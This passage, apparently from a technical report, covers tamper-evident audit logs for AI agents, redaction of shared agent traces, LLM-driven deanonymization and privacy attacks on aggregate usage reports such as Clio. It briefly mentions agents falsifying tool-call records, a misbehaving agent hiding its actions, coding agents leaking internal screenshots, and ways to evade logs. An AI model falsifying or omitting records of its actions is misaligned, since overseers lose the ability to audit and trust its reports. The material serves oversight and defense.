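An intruder who arrives when the key is A<sub>50</sub> can calculate A<sub>51</sub> and all later keys, but can't work backward to A<sub>49</sub>. This means they can't produce valid codes for altered versions of earlier entries, even if they rebuild the whole chain. The trusted machine still has A<sub>0</sub>, so it can calculate every key and check every code. Whoever runs that machine could also forge the entire log, so the method protects a company well against intruders but doesn't protect a customer against the company.

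Schneier and Kelsey warned that once an intruder controls a computer, the intruder can make it log anything, and no method can protect the entries it writes from then on. They also noted that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one. Prevention takes hardware that can't erase, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces an email in which Kelsey repeats the warning that the machine has to be trustworthy when it writes the log.

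They also noted that a computer with a fast, reliable connection doesn't need the method, because it can send each entry to the trusted machine immediately. Most agents run on computers like that, so copying events off the host provides much of the same protection. Changing keys are more useful for an agent that works offline for long periods.

### Proving that one entry belongs to the log

To check a disputed entry in a plain hash chain, an auditor needs every record from that entry up to the last hash, so confirming one approval would mean going through the records of many other runs. A Merkle tree avoids this. Software hashes each event in a batch, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. If anyone changes an event, the root changes.

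To prove that the manager's approval is in a batch of 100 events, the company hands over the record of the approval and the hash it pairs with at each level. The number of hashes shrinks from 100 to 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1 (where the number is odd, the software can pair the last hash with a copy of itself). That takes seven steps, so the proof needs seven hashes of 32 bytes:

⌈log<sub>2</sub> 100⌉ × 32 = 7 × 32 = 224 bytes

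The auditor combines the hashes in order and checks that the result matches the root. Sending the hashes of the other 99 events instead would take 3,168 bytes. The difference grows with the size of the batch, since a proof for one event in a batch of a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The Agent Flight Recorder, the logging program that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, also links each batch to the last one:

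R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> ∥ R<sub>t−1</sub>)

M<sub>t</sub> is the Merkle root of batch t, R<sub>t−1</sub> is the linked value for the previous batch, and ∥ means joining the two end to end. For the first batch, R<sub>t−1</sub> is 32 zero bytes. Anyone who keeps R<sub>t</sub> has a fingerprint of the whole log through batch t. If somebody removes batch 7, an auditor can no longer compute the published value for batch 8 from the remaining batches.

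### How well it works and what it costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions, including the last two entries. To fork the history, they recorded a second version of events from some point onward, with its own valid hashes.

| Change | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | With batch values published elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
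| Deleted event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forked history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the final entry because no later entry stores its hash. There were no false alarms. The chain detected 100% of edits, but the simulated editor can't have recomputed the later hashes. If the editor had, the plain chain would have caught nothing. The forked history is a better model of someone who controls the log, and the program detected it only by comparing it with values published outside the log.

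Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds in total, compared with 20 microseconds for plain logging. Each event took up 512 bytes, of which the chain and the batches account for only about 36. Roughly one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and the program had to sign the result, but a real product could sign batches in the background.

Other designs are also fast enough. Aegis, the gateway described by Nian and colleagues, produces records that are both chained and signed, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. That delay covers the whole interception, including a network round trip and the policy check. According to Sharif, hashing and signing take about 2 milliseconds per record.

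Speed therefore doesn't explain why so few agent systems protect their logs. Among the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. They also cite an automated scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. The scan is weaker evidence that logs go unprotected, because most of the findings concern tools that accept unchecked input from a model, and a project can have many such flaws and still protect its log. Some of the same researchers wrote the scanner, and when they ran a later version on OpenClaw, its automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as probable false positives.

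There is also no agreed format. Sharif revised the draft on August 19, 2026, and the new version expires on February 19, 2027. It is still one person's proposal to the IETF, which tells readers to cite such drafts only as "work in progress". The revision still gives August 2026 as the start of the European logging duties, although the postponement had taken effect three weeks earlier. The IETF's website also has rival drafts from May, including *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) and *AGTP-LOG* (2026). In *AGTP-LOG*, the platform that runs the log signs the entries so that an agent can't forge its own record.

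### Where to keep the latest hash

Anchoring means storing a hash where the log's owner can't change it. The Flight Recorder anchors a hash of each batch on a public blockchain, a database that many independent computers maintain so that no single owner can rewrite it. It puts only the 32-byte hash and a link to the previous one on the blockchain, not the events themselves.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-fee network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured how much computation each entry needed in 100 test transactions and multiplied it by assumed fees. The cost depends on the number of batches, so a company logging five million events a day on the low-fee network would pay about $115 a day with batches of 100, but about $1.15 with batches of 10,000. Each larger batch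 would take about three minutes to fill, and anyone who took over the host could alter the events from those three minutes before they were anchored.

Cheaper anchors are enough for most purposes.

| Anchor | Whom an auditor has to trust | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever runs the storage | Internal investigations in which the storage team is not under suspicion |
| Timestamping service, which signs a hash together with the time | The service | Disputes between parties that agreed on the service beforehand |
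| Transparency log, a public append-only Merkle tree | The log's operator, and whoever keeps copies of it | Groups of companies that already share such a log |
| Public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running | Disputes between organizations that never agreed on a neutral party |

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that an auditor must still trust the company if the company controls the append-only log, as it does with write-once storage in its own data center. A log kept in the same kind of storage under an outside provider's control is much better evidence.

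Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only the blockchain works without an earlier agreement. The argument is sound but applies to few cases. Two companies whose agents exchange tasks usually have a contract, and they could name a timestamping service in it. The recipient of the customer email has no contract with the company, but she can't use a blockchain anchor until the company or a court gives her the record and its proof. Everyone also has to know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the company, or the company could keep two histories and anchor both. The researchers didn't test the alternatives, so their results don't show that a blockchain works better in practice.

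European law presumes the integrity of data with a "qualified" timestamp from an approved provider, so an opponent in court has to show that something is wrong with the data. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed limits on agents, would anchor its log with these timestamps. Sharif estimates that each timestamp request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, which is another reason to send one hash per batch.

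*Right to History* (2026) points out that a person running an agent on her own laptop has to protect her log from the agent, not settle a dispute between organizations. She therefore needs fewer safeguards. A log that the agent can't write to, with the latest hash saved on her phone, would probably be enough.

Other people's records can serve as anchors too. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that computers regularly store each other's latest hashes, so that an intruder would have to alter several logs at once. *aiAuthZ* describes a QR-code receipt that contains a hash of the content, and 94% of these codes remained readable after forwarding, screenshots and similar handling. If the company put one in each email, the recipient would hold a hash of what the log should contain. But checking the receipt requires the company's secret key, so the recipient could check it herself only if it had a digital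 signature.

How often the company should anchor the log depends on who might tamper with it. A manager who carelessly approved the customer email doesn't know she has anything to hide until the complaint arrives the next day, so an hourly anchor would stop her from rewriting the approval unnoticed. An intruder or a misbehaving agent may want to hide an action immediately, so the company needs an anchor or an off-host copy within seconds to guard against them.

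### What an intact log does not prove

A company could protect a log perfectly against changes but record only harmless events in it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log that an agent's harness kept about itself. The hash chain flagged none of them, but a separate log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

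The paper also argues that better cryptography wouldn't reveal actions that were never logged. Suppose the company claims that its agent never sent an email without approval. If the agent did send one and the harness didn't record it, the log is identical to that of an agent that obeyed the rule. Every hash and signature is valid, so no check of the log can distinguish the two cases. A log can still refute the claim if it contains one authentic record of an unapproved email and the list of approvals is complete.

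*Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator". This can be true only in the sense that nobody has removed a recorded decision since the last anchor, because an action that bypassed the recorder was never in the log.

An auditor can only confirm that a log is complete by checking it against someone else's records. If the company's mail provider delivered 312 emails from the agent's account and the log contains 311, the auditor knows to look for the missing one. Sharif recommends that a gateway or another independent component write the log because it has no incentive to leave anything out. This protects against omissions by the agent, but not by the company if the company runs the gateway.

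Shah and Kathrotia warn that an attacker might also create gaps in the log by flooding the harness with events until its buffer overflows and it fails to record some. Sharif's draft recommends a count of events at the end of each run. This would help an auditor notice later deletions, but not events that the software never counted.

An intact log can still contain entries that were false when the software wrote them. A hash chain would have preserved both the real tool calls and the ones that OpenAI's agents falsified. It would also preserve an entry that names the manager as the approver when a colleague used the manager's computer.

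The order of entries can also mislead. If the approval comes before the sending of the email in the chain, an auditor knows that the software wrote the entries in that order, but it might have written both after the email went out. Sharif's revision requires the software to record a refusal before the action would have run. For high-risk systems, it also requires a separate entry before any action that changes something outside the agent. The software could still write an entry late and label it as early. For a payment or another serious action, the gateway could get an outside timestamp on the approval before allowing the action.

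Investigators often can't tell exactly when an intruder took over a host, so they should treat everything the host logged after the last anchor they trust as a lead to confirm with other records.

### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, lets people ask a company to delete their personal data. If the company deletes that data from a chained log entry, the entry's hash changes and the log appears to show tampering.

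Sharif replaces the entry with a "tombstone", which keeps the original's identifier, time and hash but not its content. The software that checks the chain then uses the stored hash instead of recalculating it. This preserves the chain, but a dishonest editor could replace the record of the blocked draft with a tombstone marked as a GDPR request, and the chain would still pass the check. The company should therefore log each deletion as a new event, with the names of the people who authorized it, and an auditor should compare the tombstones with the requests customers made.

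A better design stores the content in encrypted form outside the chain, which covers only a short record with a hash of the content. *aiAuthZ* and the Flight Recorder both work this way. The company can delete the encrypted text, or the key that opens it, without changing the chain. Deleting the key is especially useful for copies in backups or write-once storage, where the text is hard or impossible to erase.

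The Flight Recorder calculates each event's key from a batch key, so deleting one event's key achieves nothing while anyone still has the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the company has to destroy or replace the batch key, and that it must first arrange new keys for the other 99 events if it wants to keep them readable. Even this isn't enough if the company keeps the master secret, from which the program calculates every batch key.

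It would be simpler to encrypt each customer's data with a random key that the company can't calculate from anything else. Deleting that key would make all of that customer's texts unreadable at once. The company would also have to delete the key from its backups, and it couldn't take back anything an auditor had already decrypted. It would also have to decide whose key to use for an email about two customers.

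The hash left in the chain may still be personal data. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, and a laptop can hash all of them within minutes. If the account number is the only unknown part of a record, anyone who has the record's hash can therefore find the number by trying them all. Sharif's draft describes such fingerprints as impossible to reverse and recommends keeping them in the tombstone. This is reasonable for a long email but wrong for a short, predictable record. Elsewhere, though, the draft says companies should treat hashed personal data as personal data when someone asks for erasure.

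Adding a long random value to the content before hashing it prevents this guessing, as long as the company deletes that value together with the text. Shah and Kathrotia similarly recommend hashing identifiers with a secret key. Neither method hides the rest of the entry. If a customer called at 14:28 and the log shows that the agent opened one customer's file at 14:29, the time alone may identify her.

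Whether deleting a key counts as erasure is a legal question. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that it satisfies the GDPR. They say the answer depends on the jurisdiction, how long the company keeps records, and whether someone could link the remaining details to a person. The right to erasure also has exceptions, for example for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, so the company may be allowed to keep the disputed email for a while. A blockchain entry stays public even after such an exception ends, so a company that uses a blockchain should put only batch values on it and decide how to handle erasure requests before anchoring the first batch.

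## Sharing the trace of a single run

A company that deletes a customer's data from its own log can't delete the copies it has already sent to other people. It therefore has to decide what to remove from a trace before sharing it, and removing too much can make the trace useless.

Outside engineers need traces to find faults. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model investigate 220 failed agent runs. With the full traces, it identified the component responsible in 66% of the runs and the decisive step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Incident investigators also need traces, as METR did after the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers collect traces to study how agents behave, and courts can order companies to produce them.

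### What a trace exposes

The trace of the customer email contains details about the recipient and perhaps about another customer. It identifies the manager who approved the email, and ideally the employee who asked for it. It also contains the policy check's verdicts on two drafts, and a reader could learn from them how to get a third draft past the rule.

Many traces contain passwords and access keys as well. *Soei* (2026) reports that 16 of 45 coding-agent sessions held strings that looked like credentials, in 1,326 records. Only 44 of those records were prompts written by a person. The rest were the agents' own messages and tool calls, because agents repeat a secret as they work. Cleaning only the user's prompts would have missed nearly all of these records. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) reports a less obvious exposure, in which users pasted the names of internal servers and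 storage into 1,758 of about 231,000 sessions. An attacker could use these names to choose targets.

Agents sometimes share material from a run themselves. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that some coding agents posted screenshots in public repositories after developers asked them to prove that a change to a screen worked. The agents worked from a command line, and GitHub accepts images for code reviews only through a browser. Researchers at Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations, including customers' billing records. In 93% of cases, the repository belonged to an employee's own account, which is why one manufacturer's security team missed the leak. Its images were still online when Glow Labs contacted the company. A company's rules for sharing traces therefore have to cover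 its agents as well as its staff.

### Removing names does not make people unidentifiable

An identifier is a value that points to one person by itself, such as a name, an email address or an account number. Software can remove identifiers and check that they are gone. A reader may still be able to identify the person by combining the remaining details with what they already know or can look up. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an estimate from 2000 that a ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of the US population.

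Identifying people from anonymized data used to take skill and patience, but language models have made it easy. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models with web search on 24 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published without names. The models linked six of the interviews to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the scientist. Wen and Li report that the method in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) later identified 9 of 33 scientists in the same collection. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known attack on anonymous film ratings. When given the least information, AI agents identified 79.2% of the people, while an older matching method identified 56.0%. The agents also identified specific people from redacted records of conversations with AI.

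Nobody knows for certain who gave the Anthropic interviews, so Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial ones based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. The best models named the right person in 47% to 48% of them. Wen and Li then tried several defenses on 143 interviews for which at least one model had correctly identified the person.

| Change to the interview | Share identified, average of 12 model setups |
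|---|---|
| None (people's names already removed) | 75.1% |
| Software masks names of people, places and organizations | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| A trained model finds and removes risky passages | 35.1% |
| An AI model replaces identifying details with false ones | 34.2% |

After masking, the most successful model still identified 85.3% of the people. The masking software had changed only 0.42% of the characters, and people could be identified from ordinary phrasing, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a time period. False details protected people better, though some models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. False details would also make a trace unreliable as evidence.

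An attacker can also use the model's confidence ratings to tell which answers to trust. For the six strongest setups, between 89% and 97% of the answers the model marked as high-confidence were correct. Wrong answers also do harm, because they usually link a specific stranger to the text.

These rates don't apply to the general public. Wen and Li chose people with a visible online presence, and the 143 interviews were ones a model had already solved. In Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews, they found 43 matches they could verify, or 3.4%. A trace of an agent issuing a refund probably contains less biographical detail than an interview about someone's career, but one with a long customer complaint may contain just as much.

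### Five versions of one trace

*Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures what a shared trace exposes and whether the recipient can still use it to repair the fault. In one case, a workflow should deliver 64 rows of customer A's data, but a filter selects customer B and the workflow delivers 16 of B's rows. To fix this, an engineer has to know that the rows don't belong to the customer who asked for them, but doesn't have to know who either customer is.

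The researchers prepared the trace in several ways. Pattern-based redaction substitutes a placeholder for any text that looks like an identifier. Field deletion removes whole fields, such as the owner of each row. A *comparison fact*, such as "no row belongs to the requester", is the result of a comparison that the company makes before sharing the trace. A *pseudonym* is a made-up label that replaces an identifier everywhere in the trace. Each pseudonym here lasts for one run, so the same customer gets a different label in the next run.

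The email addresses and labels in the table are invented. A repair program read each version and proposed a correction, and a matching program compared each version with a list of 32 customers.

| Version | What it shows | Result of the repair | What the matching program found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Requester: anna@example.com. Owner of the rows: ben@example.com | 64 rows of A | A's identity, tied with two other customers |
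| Pattern-based redaction | Requester: [REDACTED]. Owner of the rows: [REDACTED] | No change, 16 rows of B | A alone |
| Fields deleted | Neither the requester nor the owner | No change, 16 rows of B | A's identity, tied with B |
| Comparison facts | Rows that belong to the requester: none. Number of owners: one | 64 rows of A | No match |
| One-run pseudonyms | Requester: K41. Owner of the rows: P07 | 64 rows of A | No match |

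Pattern-based redaction did badly on both repair and privacy. Its placeholders didn't show whether two customers were the same, so the repair program did not change the filter. A notification elsewhere in the trace still contained A's email address in an encoded form, which the matching program decoded.

The repair program could correct the filter using comparison facts or pseudonyms, without learning who A was. It changed the setting to "requested customer", and trusted software inside the company looked up the customer in the original request.

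### Results across 240 runs

The full test had 240 runs, 210 of them with a planted fault.

| Version | Faulty runs with correct output after the repair step (of 210) | Requester singled out (of 240) | Requester's full identifier or email found (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 210 | 65 | 240 |
| Pattern-based redaction | 140 | 225 | 163 |
| Fields deleted | 140 | 221 | 226 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
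| One-run pseudonyms | 210 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty of the faults left the output correct, so a program that did nothing would score 20. The 70 repairs lost to redaction were for all 60 faults involving another customer's rows and 10 of the 30 involving changed amounts.

The raw trace looks safer than the redacted one in the third column because of how the researchers scored the attack. The matching program succeeded only if the requester alone had the highest score. The requester's identifier was in the raw trace in all 240 runs, but other customers' identifiers often appeared just as clearly, which produced a tie. Redaction removed those other identifiers but left traces of the requester's, which then stood out. A person reading the raw trace could identify the requester by looking at the request.

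Off-the-shelf tools had similar problems. With Presidio, the masking software that Wen and Li also used, repairs fell to 184 and the matching program still singled out the requester in 202 runs. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding-agent sessions, uses Presidio to remove names and another program to remove credentials. The developers had agreed to publish their logs, but the people they mentioned may not have.

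Every version of the trace also recorded how many rows the customer filter had selected. An attacker who knew each customer's row count could use this number to single out the requester in 97 of the 240 runs, with any of 15 versions. When the filter has selected the wrong customer, as in the case above, the count would point to B, a bystander, instead. Removing seven counts from the version with comparison facts stopped the attack and kept all 210 repairs.

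The repair program had an advantage because the same researchers chose the comparisons it would need, so they also tried a separately written program on 42 other faulty runs. It got the right output in all 42 with the raw trace or pseudonyms, in 39 with comparison facts, and in 28 with pattern-based redaction or deleted fields. In two of the three failures with comparison facts, the trace lacked a setting for the character that separates columns in a file. In the third, the program detected that the amounts didn't add up, but this was only a side effect of selecting the wrong customer. It found two equally good plans and chose neither. A company that shares comparison facts has to guess which comparisons the recipient will need, whereas a recipient with pseudonyms can make new ones.

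A drawback of pseudonyms is that they can make it easier to tell that two traces concern the same customer and data. In one of the three workflows, an attack that tried to link traces this way scored 0.96 with one-run pseudonyms and 0.66 with comparison facts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the other two workflows, the attack scored the same on both versions. When pseudonyms stayed the same across runs, it scored 1 in all three. Some of the attack's success may come from hashes of files elsewhere in the trace, which the researchers didn't test separately.

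The zeros in the table come from a narrow test. Xu and colleagues wrote the pseudonym software to cover the same forms of identifier that the matching program searched for, and they didn't try to identify customers using a language model with web search. The customers, the three workflows and the faults were all artificial, and the repair programs chose from a short list of permitted changes. Real traces also contain more free text. In a smaller test with traces from a language model, deleting fields left the requester exposed in the agent's explanations, tool calls and tool responses in 127 of 144 runs. The results are good evidence that ordinary redaction can fail both to hide the customer and to keep the trace useful for repair, but they don't show that pseudonyms make a real customer anonymous.

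### Traces that reveal a company's methods

Even a trace without personal data can reveal how a company does its work. Many agents follow *skills*, which are written instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of task. A skill for valuing companies might contain formulas and thresholds that experts spent years refining, and an agent that follows the skill will write many of them into its trace.

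Xu, He and Fung (2026), in *REDACT*, tested how much of a skill's value a competitor could recover from traces alone. They used 75 long tasks and six AI models. On average, agents completed 68.0% of the checked steps without the private skills and 76.5% with them. Agents that had only new skills distilled from the raw traces completed up to 73.7%. The share of the benefit that passed through the traces was therefore

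(73.7 − 68.0) / (76.5 − 68.0) ≈ 67%.

The least effective way of reusing the traces passed on 45%.

The researchers' defense starts with an AI model that reads the skill and lists the key formulas, thresholds and tool choices the company wants to protect. A person removes duplicates from the list. Another model then rewrites the trace, replacing the listed items with general descriptions while keeping the final output, the tools used and the order of events. Agents given the rewritten traces did no better than agents with no skill at all. But when a model rewrote the traces without the list, one method of reuse still recovered about half of the benefit.

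The rewritten traces kept between 91.0% and 96.6% of what the researchers counted as audit evidence, such as final answers and tool names. That is enough to confirm that an agent ran a test, but perhaps not that it ran the right one. For example, an auditor who has to decide whether an agent rejected job applicants below an unlawful threshold needs to see the threshold, so the company can't abstract it away as a secret. The rewriting also left 29.4% of the protected items in the traces.

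Xu and colleagues also add watermarks, which are harmless extra actions inserted into a trace. If another company trains a model on the trace, the model may later repeat those actions, which would show that it was trained on the trace. The two simplest kinds of watermark had detection rates of at least 93.6% and false alarm rates of at most 1.9%. But a watermarked trace records actions that the agent never took, so it should never be given to an auditor or a court, though it may be acceptable in a public demonstration.

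### When a court decides

In a lawsuit, a court could order a company to hand over agent traces, as has already happened with chatbot logs. News organizations suing OpenAI over copyright asked for users' ChatGPT logs, and National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that on January 5, 2026, a US court upheld orders to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. In an earlier ruling, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), the judge relied on both de-identification and a protective order, which restricts what the recipients may do with the material. Because models can identify people so easily, the restriction on recipients may be the stronger protection.

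Redaction caused a dispute in that case too. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an allegation that the sample OpenAI delivered had so much removed that it was "unusable". If the allegation is right, this is the same failure as the lost repairs in the experiment, on a much larger scale.

A court can also undo redaction. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried to keep conversations linked to a school shooting in British Columbia confidential, but a US federal judge ordered their release with most redactions removed. A company therefore shouldn't promise users that masked details will stay hidden.

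### A release procedure

Suppose the supplier of the company's policy check wants to know why the check let the second draft of the customer email through. Before sending anything, the company should decide on the purpose, the recipient, the minimum evidence, an attack test and an expiry date, in that order.

The purpose of sharing a trace should be a question that the supplier can answer from it, such as "Why did version 7 of the personal-data rule block the first draft but not the second?" That question limits the release to one rule and two drafts, whereas "Help the supplier improve its product" would justify sending almost anything. If the supplier later wants to study something else, it should need a new release.

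Whether a reader can identify people in a trace depends on what the reader already knows. A supplier that has worked with the company's customer list can recognize people a stranger couldn't. The company should therefore name the people who will receive the trace, and have them agree in writing not to identify anyone, pass the trace on, or train a model on it. The supplier should never receive a table that links pseudonyms to real identities. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) recommends keeping any such table separate and under restricted access.

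The company can minimize the evidence it shares by starting with an empty file and adding only what the question requires, rather than deleting from the full trace. Here the supplier needs the rule, its two verdicts and the way the private detail appeared in each draft. If the agent had spelled out an account number to avoid the rule, an invented number spelled out the same way would show the problem equally well. SlotGuard similarly replaces a password with a fake in the same format. The company could replace the customer records with two statements: "the same number appears in both drafts" and "the number does not belong to the recipient". The supplier doesn't need the employee's name, the outside service's reply or the time of day.

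Research projects vary widely in how much they release. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) published 75.6 million log entries from GitHub's cloud agents, including prompts, reasoning and tool calls. They didn't ask the developers for permission, because GitHub already shows these logs to anyone who visits a public repository. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a smaller release, with labels and details about each session but no raw traces, which still lets other researchers reproduce every figure in the study.

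An AI model can help prepare the file, but a company shouldn't send its output unchecked. Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, found that models often mention what they have just taken out, such as in a comment saying that a certain password has been removed. In tests where a user withdrew an item before the model wrote the final document, another model could recover the item from about 13% of the documents. Ordinary software should therefore search the finished file for every value that was supposed to be removed.

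The attack test should include encoded and altered forms of each identifier. When Xu and colleagues searched the redacted traces with a basic matching program, they singled out the requester in 49 of 240 runs. After they added simple steps such as ignoring spaces and reading "at" as "@", the number rose to 225. The company should next try row counts, dates and anything else the recipient might already know. Finally, it can ask a language model with web search to identify everyone involved. Using an outside provider for this would disclose the trace, so a model on the company's own computers is safer. Two of the five best setups in Wen and Li's study used models that anyone can download. The search queries would still leave the company's computers. The company can avoid this by replacing the real people in a copy of the trace with invented ones, but testing that copy wouldn't show what the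 web contains about the real people.

Someone should also check that the supplier can still answer the question from the file, preferably with the program the supplier will use. If the file fails either test and more editing doesn't fix it, the supplier's engineer can read the trace on the company's own system, under supervision, without taking a copy. Per-event keys can restrict the engineer to the few relevant events.

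A shared trace needs an expiry date because the company may otherwise forget it exists. Nolan (2026) reports in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* that conversations users had shared by link appeared in Google's results in July 2026, some with names, addresses and keys to cryptocurrency wallets. The search results soon disappeared, but many of the links still worked for anyone who had them. Links that required a login and expired after two weeks would have prevented most of this exposure.

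Setting a shared trace to expire doesn't delete copies that have already been made. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* describes shared conversations that remain readable on the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages. The company can require the supplier to delete its copy by a fixed date and confirm this in writing, but it can't verify the deletion. It should log who received which version, along with a hash of the file. If the customer later asks for erasure, the company will know whom to contact, and if a copy leaks unchanged, it can use the hash to identify which release the copy came from.

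## Publishing statistics about many runs

An aggregate report gives statistics or summaries about many runs or conversations without showing any individual record. It suits the many people who want to know how agents behave but don't need to read a trace. For example, a journalist might want to know how often a company's agents email the wrong customer, and a regulator might want to compare this year's count with last year's.

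Such reports can also give the public information that nobody could get from outside. In Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), researchers at Stanford report that in over half of the conversations they studied, people handed Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

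A summary of many runs can still reveal information about one person. Suppose the company publishes the sentence "Agents answered three billing complaints at the Leeds branch, all from customers in debt." Anyone who knows that a neighbor complained there can infer that the neighbor was in debt. A bigger group doesn't always prevent this. If the phrase "emails approved without opening the draft" summarizes 60 runs and one manager approved them all, it describes only her behavior. Readers can also work out hidden figures by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the report hides the last category, readers can tell that it contains the one remaining conversation. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate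 Insight Generation*, notes more generally that releasing only aggregate text does not limit how much one record can influence that text.

### How Clio works

The best-documented system for writing such reports is Anthropic's Clio, in which AI models read the conversations so that staff don't have to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
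2. Software turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are similar.
3. The software drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A model rates each description from 1 (it could single out a person) to 5 (it identifies nobody), and the software removes those that contain private information.

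The customer email might end up in a group called "Reply to customer complaints". The blocked draft would be missing from the report unless somebody had asked about refusals in step 1.

Tamkin and colleagues checked the rating model on 1,237 examples, some with invented private details added, and it was right 98% of the time. They then ran it on 5,000 conversations. It flagged private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the answers from step 1, and none of the group descriptions. Clio recovered the topics of about 19,500 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

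Cruder summaries leak much more. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted unique strings, such as made-up email addresses, in about 60% of them. When the summaries quoted example conversations, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Only 51 of the 1,835 strings leaked, because each summary quoted very little, but each real address leaked this way would still expose its owner.

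Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per group and masked anything that looked like an identifier. No planted strings leaked, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. The missing groups held only about 7% of the planted strings, so the minimum probably removed two fifths of the topics but a much smaller share of the conversations. The absence of leaks is weak evidence of safety, because the masking program searched for the same patterns that Mehta had planted. The test also counted only exact copies, so it would have missed a description that pointed to someone without naming them.

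### Anthropic Insights and the 2026 pilot

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation in a sample. The software groups the open-ended answers much as before and tallies the multiple-choice and numerical ones.

In a pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. METR studied conversations with Claude Code, a coding agent, so its study is already an aggregate report about agents. The researchers wrote the questions and tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but never saw the Claude conversations. Anthropic's staff read every group description before sharing it. They altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, including some that described how users got around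 safeguards.

This arrangement makes mistakes hard to catch, as Anthropic acknowledges, because nobody can compare a category with the conversations behind it. If the question is what Claude did wrong, Claude will find a fault in every conversation. Titles can also exaggerate, such as "overconfidence" for a correct answer given without hedging. Anthropic therefore advises against using the open-ended groups to measure how common a harm is, and recommends fixed categories instead. A company reporting on its agents would get a better figure by using the question "Did the agent contact anyone the user had not named? Yes, no or unclear" than by counting the runs in a group titled "Unauthorized contact".

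Anthropic also tested the pilot's privacy by giving researchers at Imperial College London $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to try to identify people from the group descriptions. The researchers worked from a threat model, which lists the harms to prevent and an attacker's assumed knowledge and abilities. They identified no users and found no violation of the threat model, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated phrases distinctive of that software. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

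### An attacker who adds conversations

The threat model assumes an outsider who works only from what Anthropic publishes. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, studied someone who prepares before the report is written. Their paper appeared in March 2026, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later accepted it. They built a local copy of Clio and ran it on real WildChat conversations mixed with artificial medical ones. They assumed that the attacker could:

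- add conversations to the data through their own accounts
- read the published group descriptions
- find out which models the system used and its minimum group size
- learn the target's age, gender and at least one symptom, and had a list of diseases the target might have

The attacker tried to learn the target's disease, and could decline to answer when the report didn't reveal it.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Other conversations | Symptoms known | Targets for which the attacker gave an answer |
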